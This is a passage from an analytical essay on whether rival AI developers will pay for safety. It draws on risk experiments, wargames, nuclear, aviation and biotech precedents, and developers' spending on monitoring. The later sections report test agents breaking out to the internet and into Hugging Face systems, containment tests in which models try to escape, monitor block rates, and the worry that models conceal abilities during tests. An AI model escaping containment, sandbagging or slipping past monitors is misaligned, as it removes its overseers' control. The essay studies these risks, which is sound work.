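In the race experiment, a winner who suffered a setback lost its own earnings while the rival kept theirs, so players who chose Unsafe risked only their own money. The experiment therefore tests how competition affects people's willingness to take risks. It does not test whether they neglect harm to others, the externality at the centre of the pessimistic thesis.

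Experiments inspired by climate change do include a shared loss. *Evolutionary Dynamics of Strategic Behavior in a Collective-Risk Dilemma* describes one by Milinski and colleagues in which groups of six played ten rounds. In each round, players decided how much of their money to put into a common account. If the account ended up with at least half of the group's starting money, everyone kept what they had left. Otherwise, they all lost that money with a fixed probability.

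If that probability is 90%, a group whose members all give half keeps half for certain, while a group that gives nothing keeps a tenth on average. Players did give more when the risk was high, but most groups still narrowly missed the target, which was the worst outcome because they had paid for protection and did not get it. This counts against the argument that developers will be careful because they would suffer in a disaster too, since these players knew the danger, the target and the deadline, and would all have suffered the loss.

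Nobody knows how capable an AI system may become before people lose control of it. According to *Threshold uncertainty, early warning signals and the prevention of dangerous climate change*, groups usually coordinate well when they know exactly where a dangerous threshold lies, but their cooperation collapses when the threshold is uncertain. Even then, they cooperate more than groups that face no threshold. *Collective action within an environment of unknown unknowns* also reports less cooperation when the threshold is unknown, with mixed evidence on whether knowing the odds of each possible threshold helps.

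These findings make research that locates dangerous AI capabilities more valuable. A test that showed where control begins to fail would protect the developer that ran it, and might also give rivals a shared limit to stay within, like the one in Fudenberg and Koh's pacing plan.

In the experiment reported in *Timing Uncertainty in Collective Risk Dilemmas Encourages Group Reciprocation and Polarization*, an uncertain deadline led players to respond more to one another's contributions, but also to divide the burden less evenly. Developers don't know when a dangerous system will arrive, so early restraint by one of them might encourage others, or might leave that developer carrying most of the burden.

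Some groups do cooperate, however. Rocha, Schill and colleagues (2020), in *Cooperation in the face of thresholds, risk, and uncertainty*, ran a game with 256 Colombian fishers, who on average kept cooperating when they faced thresholds. People who make a living from a shared resource may handle such problems better than strangers in a laboratory, and a handful of AI developers who meet repeatedly may resemble the fishers in this way. *Communicating sentiment and outlook reverses inaction against collective risks* describes a game in which messages about mood and expectations also improved results, because cooperative players kept contributing after the group had fallen behind, although committed free riders ignored the messages.

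A free rider matters less in these threshold games than it might in AI. If one of six players gives nothing, the other five can still reach the target by giving more. But if a single careless developer can cause a disaster, extra precautions by the others may not prevent it. Polborn's model assumes this, with the loosest restrictions determining the danger. In that case, the success of willing contributors in the games overstates what careful developers could achieve. The games are a better guide if careful developers can offset a careless one, for instance by sharing defences or control methods.

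The threshold games in the climate experiments also lack a prize for being ahead. Contributors lose money, but no rival overtakes them and takes the market. The race experiment has this competition but no shared harm. A version of Fernández Domingos and Han's game in which one player's setback wiped out both players' earnings would combine competition with shared harm.

### Officials and executives in simulated crises

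Simulation games are less controlled than experiments, but their players and choices are more realistic. Armies have used wargames since the late 18th century, but researchers had not yet used role-play to study the future of AI, according to *Exploring AI Futures Through Role Play* (2019). That paper describes an early version of the game Intelligence Rising.

In the game Intelligence Rising, teams play the governments of the United States and China and developers such as Alphabet, Microsoft and Baidu. As AI becomes more powerful, facilitators tell the teams the consequences of their decisions. Unlike the volunteers in the race experiment, these players can bargain, form alliances, and break their promises. Facilitators who had run 43 games over four years reported that races tended to destabilise the simulated world. Players often reached international agreements but struggled to make them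 last.

These reports show how a race might develop and which problems a treaty would have to withstand, but they are poor evidence of how often real governments would race. The designers decide how dangerous racing is and what cooperation can achieve, and the players know that no one will lose a company or an election. The findings are also based on the facilitators' experience of the games, and no comparison group played under different incentives.

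RAND runs shorter exercises, in which 10 to 16 people spend two hours on a single crisis. They usually play senior American officials advising the president, and receive new information halfway through. According to RAND's Girven, the team had run 52 of these exercises across nine scenarios by October 2025, with players including policymakers, researchers and industry leaders.

Predd, Chessen and Smith (2025), in *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario*, describe six sessions that began with intelligence reports of a $200 billion Chinese programme to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. An American company then claimed to have built it and asked the government for support. Players most worried about falling behind China recommended speeding up American development or hindering China's. Players most worried about safety were willing to give up some of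 the American lead for an understanding with Beijing.

Players who thought the first country to arrive would gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, even if it meant bypassing the government's normal procedures. A similar belief drives the race in Gan's model. The players had no agreed way to judge whether the advantage would last, and many wanted the government to be able to assess this quickly. Better evidence that latecomers can catch up might therefore reduce the pressure to race, even if nobody's values changed. But every player was on the American side, so the sessions could not test whether China would have accepted an understanding or kept to it.

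*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Robot Insurgency Scenario* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) reports on four sessions of a second scenario, which dealt directly with loss of control. Each session opened with a huge cyberattack from an unknown source. Players at first favoured incompatible responses, depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists or a rogue AI. Halfway through, they learned that AI agents beyond anyone's control had caused the attack and were still spreading. Many then thought that it might be nearly impossible to respond effectively.

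The players wanted ways to analyse AI models quickly, backup systems for critical infrastructure, and a plan for finding compromised machines and shutting them down. All of these would have to exist before the attack, and the players believed the United States had not prepared such a plan. Smith and colleagues designed the exercise to find out what officials would wish they had, and the answers are useful for that purpose. But the players did not have to pay for these measures from a limited budget, or explain to a president why the money should not go towards staying ahead of China.

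## What happened with other dangerous technologies

Unlike the officials in RAND's exercises, generals, power companies, aircraft makers and biologists have had to give up money, readiness or time to keep dangerous technologies under control. Four cases had different enough outcomes to help explain what made people accept these sacrifices: locks on nuclear weapons, inspections of nuclear power plants, the certification of airliners, and a pause in genetic engineering.

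### Locks on nuclear weapons

By 1960 the United States had stationed nuclear weapons with allied forces across Western Europe. American law required Americans to keep custody of the weapons, but in practice custody could mean one 18-year-old sentry with a carbine beside a loaded aircraft with a German or Turkish pilot. Members of Congress's Joint Committee on Atomic Energy toured the bases late that year. In a closed hearing (Joint Committee on Atomic Energy, 1962), the committee's chairman, Chet Holifield, recalled finding only token custody and fearing "a Colonel's Revolt". Harold Agnew, a weapons scientist who advised the committee, had suggested an electronic lock that would keep a weapon from working until somebody entered a code. Such locks became known as permissive action links.

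The armed services were reluctant. The Joint Chiefs of Staff argued that no single device could increase both safety and readiness. A commander who needs a code can't fire if the enemy has destroyed the headquarters that holds it. Their chairman, General Lyman Lemnitzer, told the committee that a rushed device could in effect disarm American forces. His worry was reasonable, since one base the committee visited relied on local commercial telephone lines to reach NATO's commander in Paris. The Joint Chiefs saw the choice much as Armstrong and his co-authors model it, with every precaution reducing capability.

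In *Atomic Stockpiles* (1961), a top-secret State Department memorandum, a department lawyer objected that this premise assumed what it was supposed to prove. He also objected to the military alone weighing safety against readiness. The Joint Chiefs called the weapons adequately safe within the limits of operational requirements, so nobody outside the military could tell where they had compromised on safety. Yet others would have borne the consequences of a mistake. A single accidental detonation could have ended the programme of stationing weapons with allies, or started a war if a local commander took it for an attack. The lawyer wanted the military to state what readiness required, other departments to judge the effects in their own fields, and the president to settle disagreements.

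President Kennedy settled the question of whether to put locks on the nuclear weapons sent to NATO. According to the National Security Archive, he and his national security adviser stopped sending weapons to allies until plans for the locks were under way, so the armed services could not extend their deployments without accepting more control. His order of 6 June, the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962), came with five options from his science adviser, Jerome Wiesner. The cheapest, at about $3 million, covered only the allies' most exposed weapons. Kennedy chose the most expensive, at about $23 million, which covered every weapon sent to NATO commands, including those of American forces. That was less than 0.05 per cent of annual defence spending, so money was hardly the obstacle. The loss of readiness was also adjustable, since the American custodian on the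 spot could, as Wiesner pointed out, hold the code if necessary.

Progress was still slow. Wiesner expected installation to finish by August 1964, and the National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave the programme priority over nearly everything else. But when Greece and Turkey clashed in 1974, the secretary of defense learned that many battlefield weapons still had no locks, and fitting them took another two years. The committee that had started the campaign also opposed locks on weapons aboard American ships, because it thought locks might cause delay and saw little risk of seizure there. The services came to accept locks partly because they could then scatter weapons out of the enemy's reach in a crisis without losing control of them. As with RLHF, the control method gained support more easily once it let its owner do more.

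### Sharing the locks with a rival

An unauthorised Soviet launch would have killed Americans, so the United States had a selfish reason to help its enemy keep control of its nuclear weapons. American officials described the idea of the locks to the Soviet Union in the early 1960s. But when China sought similar help in the 1990s, the United States declined.

*Keep Your Enemies Safer* (2024), by Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, compares decisions about whether to share nuclear weapon locks with rivals and argues that much depends on how complex the technology is. Officials can explain a simple lock in a speech, but engineers have to pass on the know-how for a complex one by working together. That takes trust between the two sides' experts and may reveal how the weapons work. A strategic objection to sharing is that a country that trusts its locks may keep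 more weapons ready to fire.

Cooperation on less sensitive matters went further. In *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, Hecker (2026), a former director of the Los Alamos weapons laboratory, recalls that the two countries began to work together on nuclear science, nuclear power, and civil safety and security after their political opening in the early 1970s. He says China had started late and was eager to learn. Contacts between their weapons laboratories collapsed in 1999, when a congressional committee accused China of stealing American warhead designs. By July 2026, according to NTI (2026), a nonprofit organisation that works on nuclear security, strategic competition had stopped official engagement on the subject, and only unofficial talks among experts continued.

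Whether an AI developer can share a control method without helping its rivals catch up depends on what the method reveals. A developer could publish a procedure for shutting down a runaway agent without telling rivals how to build a better one. But if using the method requires knowing how the developer trained its model, sharing it would also give rivals some of the knowledge that keeps the developer ahead.

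### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979, a reactor at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania partly melted down. That same year, American power companies founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) to inspect one another's plants. They did not wait for advice from the commission that President Carter had appointed, though they could expect harsher regulation if they did nothing. The *Supplemental Views* that accompanied the commission's report mention INPO and a new reinsurance programme as steps the industry had already taken after "comprehending the cost of this accident". This contradicts Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010), which says the companies founded INPO on the commission's advice.

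Shared liability gave the companies another reason. Under the Price-Anderson Act, as Congress amended it in 1975, the owner of every reactor had to contribute up to $5 million towards the damages from a serious accident at any other. Devanney, a scathing critic of government regulation of nuclear power, argues that Three Mile Island made the companies realise that they were one another's insurers. They also shared the risk that public fear after another accident would close every plant in the country. Rees's *Hostages of Each Other*, the standard study of INPO, draws on more than a hundred interviews and describes appalling safety practices before Three Mile Island and a dramatic improvement afterwards.

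This kind of mutual policing is more worthwhile when a group has many members. In the earlier example with three developers, a safety measure that cost 2 was worth only 1.5 to them jointly. If 50 companies each stood to lose as much, the same measure would be worth 25. A handful of AI developers would gain less from policing one another, unless each stood to lose far more from a disaster.

James Ellis, then INPO's chief executive, explained its methods to a presidential commission in August 2010. According to World Nuclear News' *Nuclear the example for safety culture*, teams from INPO and other power companies review each plant about every two years, and the company's chief executive hears the criticism in person. The plant's numerical grade affects the price of its insurance. In its first 15 years, INPO also persuaded some companies to shut down a plant or delay its opening until they had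 fixed a problem. Slides by Ellis list confidentiality among the features that make companies accountable. A manager will probably admit more to an inspector who won't make it public. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies* reports that INPO also benefited from dealing separately with workers, managers and executives, and from the habits of the nuclear navy, which supplied its first head.

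According to Ellis, a typical American reactor produced about 63% of its maximum output in the 1980s and about 91% by 2010. Automatic shutdowns at the average reactor fell from about seven a year to none, and workers' routine exposure to radiation fell by a factor of six.

These are mostly measures of reliability, though, which a company would want even if it cared nothing for its neighbours. They are weaker evidence about the chance of a disaster. American reactors have run for roughly 4,500 reactor-years since 1979 without another meltdown. If each reactor's yearly risk of a meltdown had been one in 1,000, the chance of such a record would have been about 1%, and at one in 5,000 it would have been about 41%. So the record makes a very high risk unlikely, but we can't use it to distinguish a moderate risk from a tiny one.

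Critics at the time doubted that nuclear safety had improved enough. The Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, complained in *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996) that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) had left some high-priority safety issues open for nearly 20 years. At a U.S. Senate hearing in 1998, David Lochbaum of the Union of Concerned Scientists said that only some indicators showed plants getting safer.

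The same hearing also produced good evidence for the optimists. Steven Fetter of the credit-rating agency Fitch testified that when the NRC put a plant on its watch list, the owner's share price usually fell and its borrowing costs rose. Investors relied on the regulator's judgement to punish poor safety, so they did not have to inspect reactors themselves. Fetter also complained that investors could not predict that judgement, and Lochbaum wanted clearer criteria for shutting a plant down. Markets can evidently price hidden dangers when a competent outsider assesses them, but those prices can be no more accurate than the assessments.

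### Why other industries found INPO hard to copy

In 1979 most American power companies were regional monopolies whose prices the states set, so a company lost no customers by showing a neighbouring one how to run a nuclear plant better. Wolak and Taylor, economists at Stanford, praise the monitoring and incentives of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but warn that the later restructuring of the electricity industry created new conflicts between public safety and companies' finances.

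Oil companies do compete, and they tried to adapt the model after an explosion on the Deepwater Horizon drilling rig in 2010 killed 11 workers and caused an enormous spill. The presidential commission on the disaster argued that an industry's reputation, and perhaps its survival, depends on its worst performers. Oil & Gas Journal's *The spill report* found the idea of self-policing intriguing, but expected companies to worry about exposing commercial secrets. In 2011 the industry set up a safety centre within its main lobbying organisation, although the commission had called for an independent body. INPO is not allowed to lobby for nuclear power. AI developers guard their training methods closely, so anybody designing a similar institution for them would face the same concern about commercial secrets.

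Japan's power companies had the same reason as the American ones to fear a disaster at someone else's plant, but that did not prevent the Fukushima accident of March 2011. They all suffered from it, and within 14 months every reactor in the country was idle. The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) identifies the lack of a strong safety culture as an important contributing cause. The American companies acted after an accident that frightened them all but released little radiation, and AI developers may not get a warning that does so little harm.

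INPO still works alongside the regulator, the NRC, rather than replacing it. William Reilly, who co-chaired the oil spill commission, praised INPO as a complement to government oversight and not a substitute. INPO wrote a section of the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety*, published in May 2026.

### Airliners and the Boeing 737 MAX

Aviation looks like the optimists' best case. Crashes are widely reported, and investigators can usually establish the cause from the wreckage and flight recorders. Passengers can choose not to fly, and the families of those killed can sue. A manufacturer can't sell an airliner until a regulator has certified the design. Airlines compete fiercely on fares, but they share safety information because a crash on one airline scares the customers of all of them. In 1998 American airlines, manufacturers and the Federal Aviation Administration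 (FAA) began to pool their data and study the common causes of accidents. They aimed to cut the risk of death by 80% in ten years, and the FAA put the reduction at 83%.

This success extends beyond rich democracies. In a profile by the philanthropic organisation Schmidt Sciences, Ding says China often leads the world on measures of safety in aviation and nuclear power, which he calls puzzling. Rival countries can therefore both be careful with a dangerous technology, at least when neither expects to gain a military advantage by being careless.

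The 737 MAX shows how competition can weaken even this system. In December 2010, the European manufacturer Airbus announced a version of its A320 with much more efficient engines. American Airlines, one of Boeing's most important customers, ordered it the following July. Within weeks, Boeing responded with a plan to put new engines on the 737, a 1960s design, because developing a new airliner would have taken years longer.

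The larger engines changed the way the aircraft handled. Boeing added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated it was too high, and the version it put into service relied on a single sensor. Boeing also wanted airlines to be able to move pilots from older 737s to the MAX without expensive simulator training, and had promised Southwest Airlines $1 million off each aircraft if the training proved necessary. Boeing employees misled the FAA about the software, and the pilots' manuals didn't mention it.

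On 29 October 2018, a sensor failed on a Lion Air Boeing 737 MAX flying from Jakarta, the plane's software repeatedly forced the nose down, and all 189 people on board died. FAA specialists estimated that, without a fix, the fault could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA warned pilots but let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software. An Ethiopian Airlines crash on 10 March 2019 killed another 157 people, and regulators around the world grounded the MAX. It did not carry American passengers again until the end of 2020.

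Homeland Security News Wire's *Big AI Wants to Slow Down AI Research* cites the disaster as a clear precedent for self-regulation failing under competitive pressure. That is fair, because the FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees. But the grounding cost Boeing around $20 billion, far more than it could have lost on the discounts to Southwest. A company that had correctly judged the danger would have paid for a second sensor and for the training out of self-interest. The pressure from Airbus was immediate, while a crash seemed unlikely, and the people judging that risk worked for Boeing, which was in a hurry. Even a very large penalty deters a company little if it underestimates the chance of having to pay.

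Aviation recovered because people could learn from its failures. Investigators connected two crashes within months, regulators had the power to ground every Boeing 737 MAX, and most of the world's airliners were other models and kept flying. Pessimists about AI can reply that a serious loss of control might leave nobody able to shut the systems down.

### The pause in genetic engineering

In July 1974, the biochemist Paul Berg and ten colleagues published a letter asking scientists around the world to postpone certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms. They worried about experiments that would give bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or insert genes from cancer viruses. Researchers generally complied. In February 1975, about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed to resume most of the work under precautions that increased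 with the danger, including more secure laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. In June 1976, the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into rules for the research it funded.

Several things made restraint easier. Most experiments stopped for only months, and everyone stopped together, so nobody fell far behind. Laboratory workers would probably have been the first victims of an accident, so the scientists were partly protecting themselves. They could see what rivals were doing from papers, conferences and gossip, and most of the American scientists depended on a funder that could cut off their money. In the terms of the earlier models, defectors had little to gain and a good chance of being caught.

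Commercial interest in the technique predated the meeting. Stanford applied for a patent on it in November 1974, and Genentech, the first company built on it, opened in 1976. Soon several groups were racing to produce insulin in bacteria. Early in 1977, a team at the University of California, San Francisco, cloned the rat insulin gene using a piece of carrier DNA that the health institutes had not yet certified. The researchers destroyed the material and repeated the work with an approved carrier, but the episode shows how quickly competition began to strain the rules.

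Homeland Security News Wire contrasts the scientific rivals of 1975, who could restrain themselves, with commercial rivals, who rarely do. The insulin race suggests the division is less clear, since the San Francisco team were academics. The difference by 1977 was that being first had become more valuable. The health institutes began to relax the rules a year or two later, as evidence accumulated that the work was less dangerous than scientists had feared. Asilomar therefore never tested whether researchers would keep up precautions for decades against a real and growing hazard.

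### Which of these conditions hold for AI

| Case | Who would pay for an accident | Could rivals see each other's precautions? | What brought the investment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapon locks | Host countries, and perhaps everyone | No | Pressure from Congress and an order from the president |
| American nuclear power | Neighbours and every other operator | Yes, through mutual inspection | A frightening accident, shared liability and a regulator |
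| Airliners | Passengers, airlines and the manufacturer | Mostly, through certification and accident reports | Certification, lawsuits and passengers' fear |
| Recombinant DNA | Laboratory workers first, perhaps the public | Mostly, through normal scientific contact | Scientists' own concern, then their funder's rules |

Askell and colleagues list five factors that make cooperation among AI developers more likely: trust, a large shared gain from cooperating, a small loss for anyone who cooperates when others don't, a small gain for anyone who cheats, and a large shared loss if everyone cheats. These factors fit these cases well. American nuclear operators faced a large shared loss and, as monopolies, had little to gain by cheating. Boeing shared its industry's fear of crashes, but it stood to lose many orders to Airbus if it took longer. AI developers are more like Boeing because they also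 lose by falling behind.

Some AI accidents are visible. The Homeland Security News Wire article mentions OpenAI agents that hacked another company, and such incidents can affect AI developers somewhat as Three Mile Island affected power companies. But other AI failures are concealed and, unlike a crash, can go unnoticed. Blame is also harder to assign than after a crash, because the developer holds most of the records and a business may have altered the model or connected it to other systems before it failed.

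Product cycles differ even more. Boeing took almost six years from launching the MAX program to delivering the first plane, and considered that a rush. Frontier developers replace their best models within months, so an investigation like those that follow plane crashes might finish after everyone has stopped using the model. Fast replacement lets a developer correct a known fault quickly, as OpenAI did after an update made its model too flattering, but it leaves outsiders little time to find unknown faults.

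Governments have begun to hire people who understand AI. Britain's AI Security Institute employs researchers who test frontier models, but it can't block a model's release the way an aviation regulator can block the sale of an airliner. The FAA had both technical staff and that authority, but it still approved the flawed Boeing 737 MAX because Boeing's employees had so much of the knowledge about the plane. The knowledge gap is wider for AI regulators, since developers know far more than anyone else about their unreleased models.

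Four cases can't show how often competitors invest enough, especially since these were picked for their different outcomes. They also can't isolate a cause. American power companies in the 1980s had shared liability, a regulator, monopoly profits and a recent scare all at once, so we can't tell whether INPO would have worked without one of them. Where no catastrophe happened, the reason may be good precautions, an exaggerated danger or luck. The technology in all four cases was also passive, since reactors and bombs can fail in complicated ways but don't learn which tests the inspectors use.

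## What developers spend on control and what it has bought

President Kennedy's science adviser could offer him five ways of locking NATO's nuclear weapons, each with a price. Nobody outside a frontier developer could draw up a similar list of ways to control AI. Developers publish some figures on the computing power and staff they devote to safety, but they choose which figures to publish and what counts as safety. OpenAI and Anthropic have published the most detailed figures.

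| Developer and date | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, July 2023 | 20% | Share of the computing power secured by then, promised to one team over four years |
| Anthropic, July 2026 | About 6% | Safety's share of the computing power used for AI research in one week |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | About 20% | Extra computing power for monitoring, relative to the work it monitors |
| Anthropic, April to November 2026 | More than 250 people | Staff moved to safety and security from other work |

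### OpenAI's promise to its superalignment team

In July 2023, OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI much more intelligent than themselves. It gave the team four years and promised it a fifth of the computing power the company had secured by then. Because that amount was fixed, it would become a smaller share of the total as the company added computing power. If a developer's computing power doubles every year, a fifth of its initial total is only 1.25% of its total four years later.

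The team lasted less than a year. In May 2024 its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, resigned within hours of each other, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *OpenAI 2024-2025* (2026), an online history critical of the company, describes a team that struggled to get computing power while OpenAI redirected that power to commercial models. People who knew the team's work told Fortune at the time that OpenAI had repeatedly refused its requests for chips and never gave it the promised fifth of computing power. OpenAI dissolved the team and said it would spread the work across its research groups.

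The reorganisation may have made sense, since the people who train a model are well placed to make it controllable. But it removed the only group that could tell whether OpenAI was keeping its promise. As demand for AI grew, OpenAI had to give up more sales or development speed for every chip it gave the team, and nobody outside the company could make it keep that promise.

### How Anthropic divides its computing power

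*Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which Anthropic published in September 2026, estimates that about 6% of the computing power the company used for AI research between 13 and 20 July went to safety work. Within the research that AI itself carried out, the share was about 12%. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that the company called these figures conservative, because it counted work as capability work if it advanced safety and capability equally.

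This rule can greatly change safety's reported share. Suppose another 10% of the computing power served both aims equally, as RLHF arguably does. Safety's share would be 6% by Anthropic's rule, 11% if the company split that work evenly, and 16% if it counted all of it as safety. A developer that wanted to look responsible could therefore more than double its reported safety effort without changing how it used its computing power.

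News organisations disagreed about what Anthropic had measured. Ghaffary's *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development* reported that 6% to 12% of the company's computing resources went to "safety monitoring", which is only one kind of safety work. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) interpreted the 12% as the share of all research computing used for AI-led research. Soni and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging* interpreted the 12% as the share of AI-led research devoted to safety, which is the more common reading.

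Anthropic also uses its chips for work other than research. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* reports, based on the company's stock-market filing, that Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on computing in the first half of 2026, and that at least $5.93 billion of that paid for training, research and internal use. If the July week was typical, safety research cost about $360 million over those six months, or 4% of the whole computing bill. This estimate is rough, partly because internal use includes work other than AI research.

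That 4% is close to the 5% Gan assumed in his model of a three-way race. In the model, a much larger share made disaster considerably less likely.

Anthropic could afford to spend more on safety research. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the company held about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June. But it doesn't have enough chips to meet customer demand, and it orders new capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so in the short run any extra computing power for safety has to come from customers or from capability research. In the first half of 2026, each dollar that Anthropic spent on serving customers brought in almost $7 of revenue. At that average rate, the computing power behind $360 million of safety research could have earned about $2.4 billion, so the revenue given up can be several times what the research costs.

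Anthropic did not disclose its spending on safety research in its draft prospectus, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. The company described the returns on its safety investments as unclear, and warned that safety research competes with model development for computing power, money and skilled researchers. Shareholders cannot tell from such a filing whether Anthropic spends more on safety than it did a year ago, whereas credit-rating agencies could see when the nuclear regulator put a power plant on its watch list.

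The company also told investors that it has to make AI more powerful to make it safer, as The Business Times' *Safer AI through more powerful models* reports. The argument has some merit, because researchers can't study the faults of a system that doesn't exist yet. But a developer that applied it to its accounts could count almost any training run as safety investment. Anthropic's conservative counting rule at least prevents that. Mowshowitz thinks the filing plays down how much Anthropic is willing to sacrifice for safety. A company selling shares has a reason to do that, just as it has a reason to stress its sacrifices to recruits and legislators.

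### People who changed jobs

Anthropic moved about 150 product engineers to security work from April 2026, according to Fortune (2026). In late November, Amodei announced that dozens of technical employees had moved to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and that more than 100 others, including some senior team leaders, were following. Most of those who had already moved had worked on training or running models, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September. If these groups do not overlap, at least one in 20 employees had moved or were moving.

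The later transfers are better evidence of a sacrifice. When researchers stop improving the way a company trains its models, its next model arrives later or is less capable, and rivals can gain ground. Losing product engineers does less to delay or weaken the next model. Security also protects the company's most valuable trade secrets from theft, so the company would want it even if it had no fear of losing control of AI.

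None of these numbers shows the size of the safety staff. If a company with 500 people on safety and 2,000 on capability moves 100 from capability to safety and then hires 1,100 capability researchers, its safety staff grows to 600 but falls from 20% to 17% of the research staff. Anthropic's revenue was 14 times as high in the first half of 2026 as a year earlier, so new hiring could easily outweigh transfers of this size.

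Safety's share looks larger when measured by publications, as in the 16% that Strauss and colleagues found. A paper that needed one researcher and a few chips counts for as much as one that needed a large training run. Companies also have more reason to keep capability findings secret than safety findings, which raises safety's share of the papers they publish.

### What monitoring costs

OpenAI's second figure of 20% followed a failure of control. In July 2026 the company disclosed that agents being tested for hacking ability had gained unauthorized access to the internet and broken into parts of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI then extended its monitoring. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes how detectors that use little compute examine a model's internal activity at every token,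 a small unit of text. They pass suspicious cases to AI investigators, which check what the model did and the reasoning it wrote down. If the investigators find a likely breach of a critical security boundary, OpenAI expects its staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

OpenAI estimated that its new safety monitoring adds 20% to the computing power needed for the work being monitored. If that work made up a tenth of OpenAI's computing, the monitoring would add 2% to the total. Xataka's *Qué significa que las empresas de IA estén teniendo problemas de alineación* explains that the 20% is not a share of OpenAI's chips, budget or researchers, although its headline suggests that AI companies now put 20% of their resources into alignment. OpenAI said it would not bill customers for the extra computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI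 puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*.

A developer has much better commercial reasons to pay for monitoring than for the research that OpenAI promised in 2023. Monitoring protects the developer's own computers and reputation first, and its cost rises automatically as the developer runs more agents. Research into controlling far more intelligent systems may bring benefits only years later, and rivals share them. So a developer's total spending on safety could rise quickly while it neglected the problem that the pessimists worry about.

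Restricting a dangerous model does not necessarily free computing power for safety either. On 7 August, after early signs that its Astra model might have critical hacking abilities, OpenAI confined work on it to more secure environments. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in the following week, the chips allocated to reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) fell by 59% for Astra-class models and rose by 17% for other models, as researchers found other uses for them. Because the other models had been using about three times as many chips, their increase offset 85% of the fall, and the total dropped by only about 2%.

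OpenAI also reports that most of the chips used for Astra-class training runs between 20 July and 6 August went to runs testing new safety and security measures. But the total used for Astra-class runs was sharply reduced, and the company does not disclose it.

### Who checks the figures

An audit would settle some of these uncertainties. Anthropic plans to let outside evaluators work inside the company and track measures such as how it divides its computing power. Amodei (2026) writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the first evaluators have started. They could check whether a week in July was typical and whether Anthropic followed its own counting rule.

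Comparing developers would be harder, because an evaluator at one company cannot make another use the same definition, and each developer would have a reason to argue for the definition that made it look best. One developer might count defences against hackers as safety work and another as ordinary running costs. A common standard would have to specify at least which activities count, how to divide work that serves two purposes, whether the total includes all computing or only research computing, and what period to measure.

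### What the controls have caught

In August, about 30,000 AI agents at a time were doing research and engineering on Anthropic's main internal platform. An automatic monitor checked every action before an agent could carry it out. It assessed more than a billion decisions that month and blocked more than 21,000 of them, or one in 47,000. A second system looks for slower or more scattered problems after agents have acted. Mint reports that this system flags about 100,000 records a week for further automatic review and that about 50 of the most serious reach a human.

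The figures show that the monitoring operates on a large scale, but not how many harmful actions it missed, which matters most. If all 21,000 blocked actions were harmful and the monitor catches 99% of such actions, it missed about 200. If it catches 90%, it missed about 2,300. But many of the blocked actions may have been harmless. Evaluators could estimate the catch rate by planting harmful actions among the ordinary ones and counting how many the monitor stops.

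OpenAI tests containment similarly. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes how the company has teams of its strongest models try to reach the internet, escape from their enclosures and contact agents they are supposed to be isolated from. OpenAI now trains frontier models without live internet access and has introduced safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Repeated attacks are a much better test than a count of blocked actions, but they can still make containment look stronger than it is, since a model that concealed its abilities might hold back during the test.

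Anthropic's extra security staff have also helped it find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said that AI tools were finding problems on this scale throughout the industry. The repairs are useful, but they also mean that one of the most safety-conscious developers had been training frontier models on systems with thousands of security flaws.

Most of these measures contain or watch a model. Progress in understanding models has been slower. In his September essay, Amodei accepted that researchers still understand only a tiny fraction of what happens inside models, according to Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026). He used interpretability as his example of a race to the top, but on 3 December 2026 Jack Lindsey announced that Anthropic's interpretability team was moving away from trying to explain neural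 networks completely, which had proved difficult, and towards work that could improve safety within 18 months.

Lindsey's team has made good progress with tools that translate a model's internal activity into ordinary text, and Anthropic already uses such tools in its monitoring. But the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence, and a short deadline leaves less time for research that might one day provide a better one. Britain's AI Security Institute reported in the same month that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

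The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has campaigned for a pause in AI development, asks a panel of experts to grade developers' overall practices for its AI Safety Index. In the December 2025 edition, Anthropic and OpenAI scored highest of eight companies, with a C+ each. No company got more than a D for existential safety, which includes its plans for controlling AI that surpasses people. The panel relied mainly on what companies had published or told the institute, so a developer could lose marks for secrecy as well as for neglect. The grades came before the incidents and new controls of 2026.

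### Capability at twice the speed

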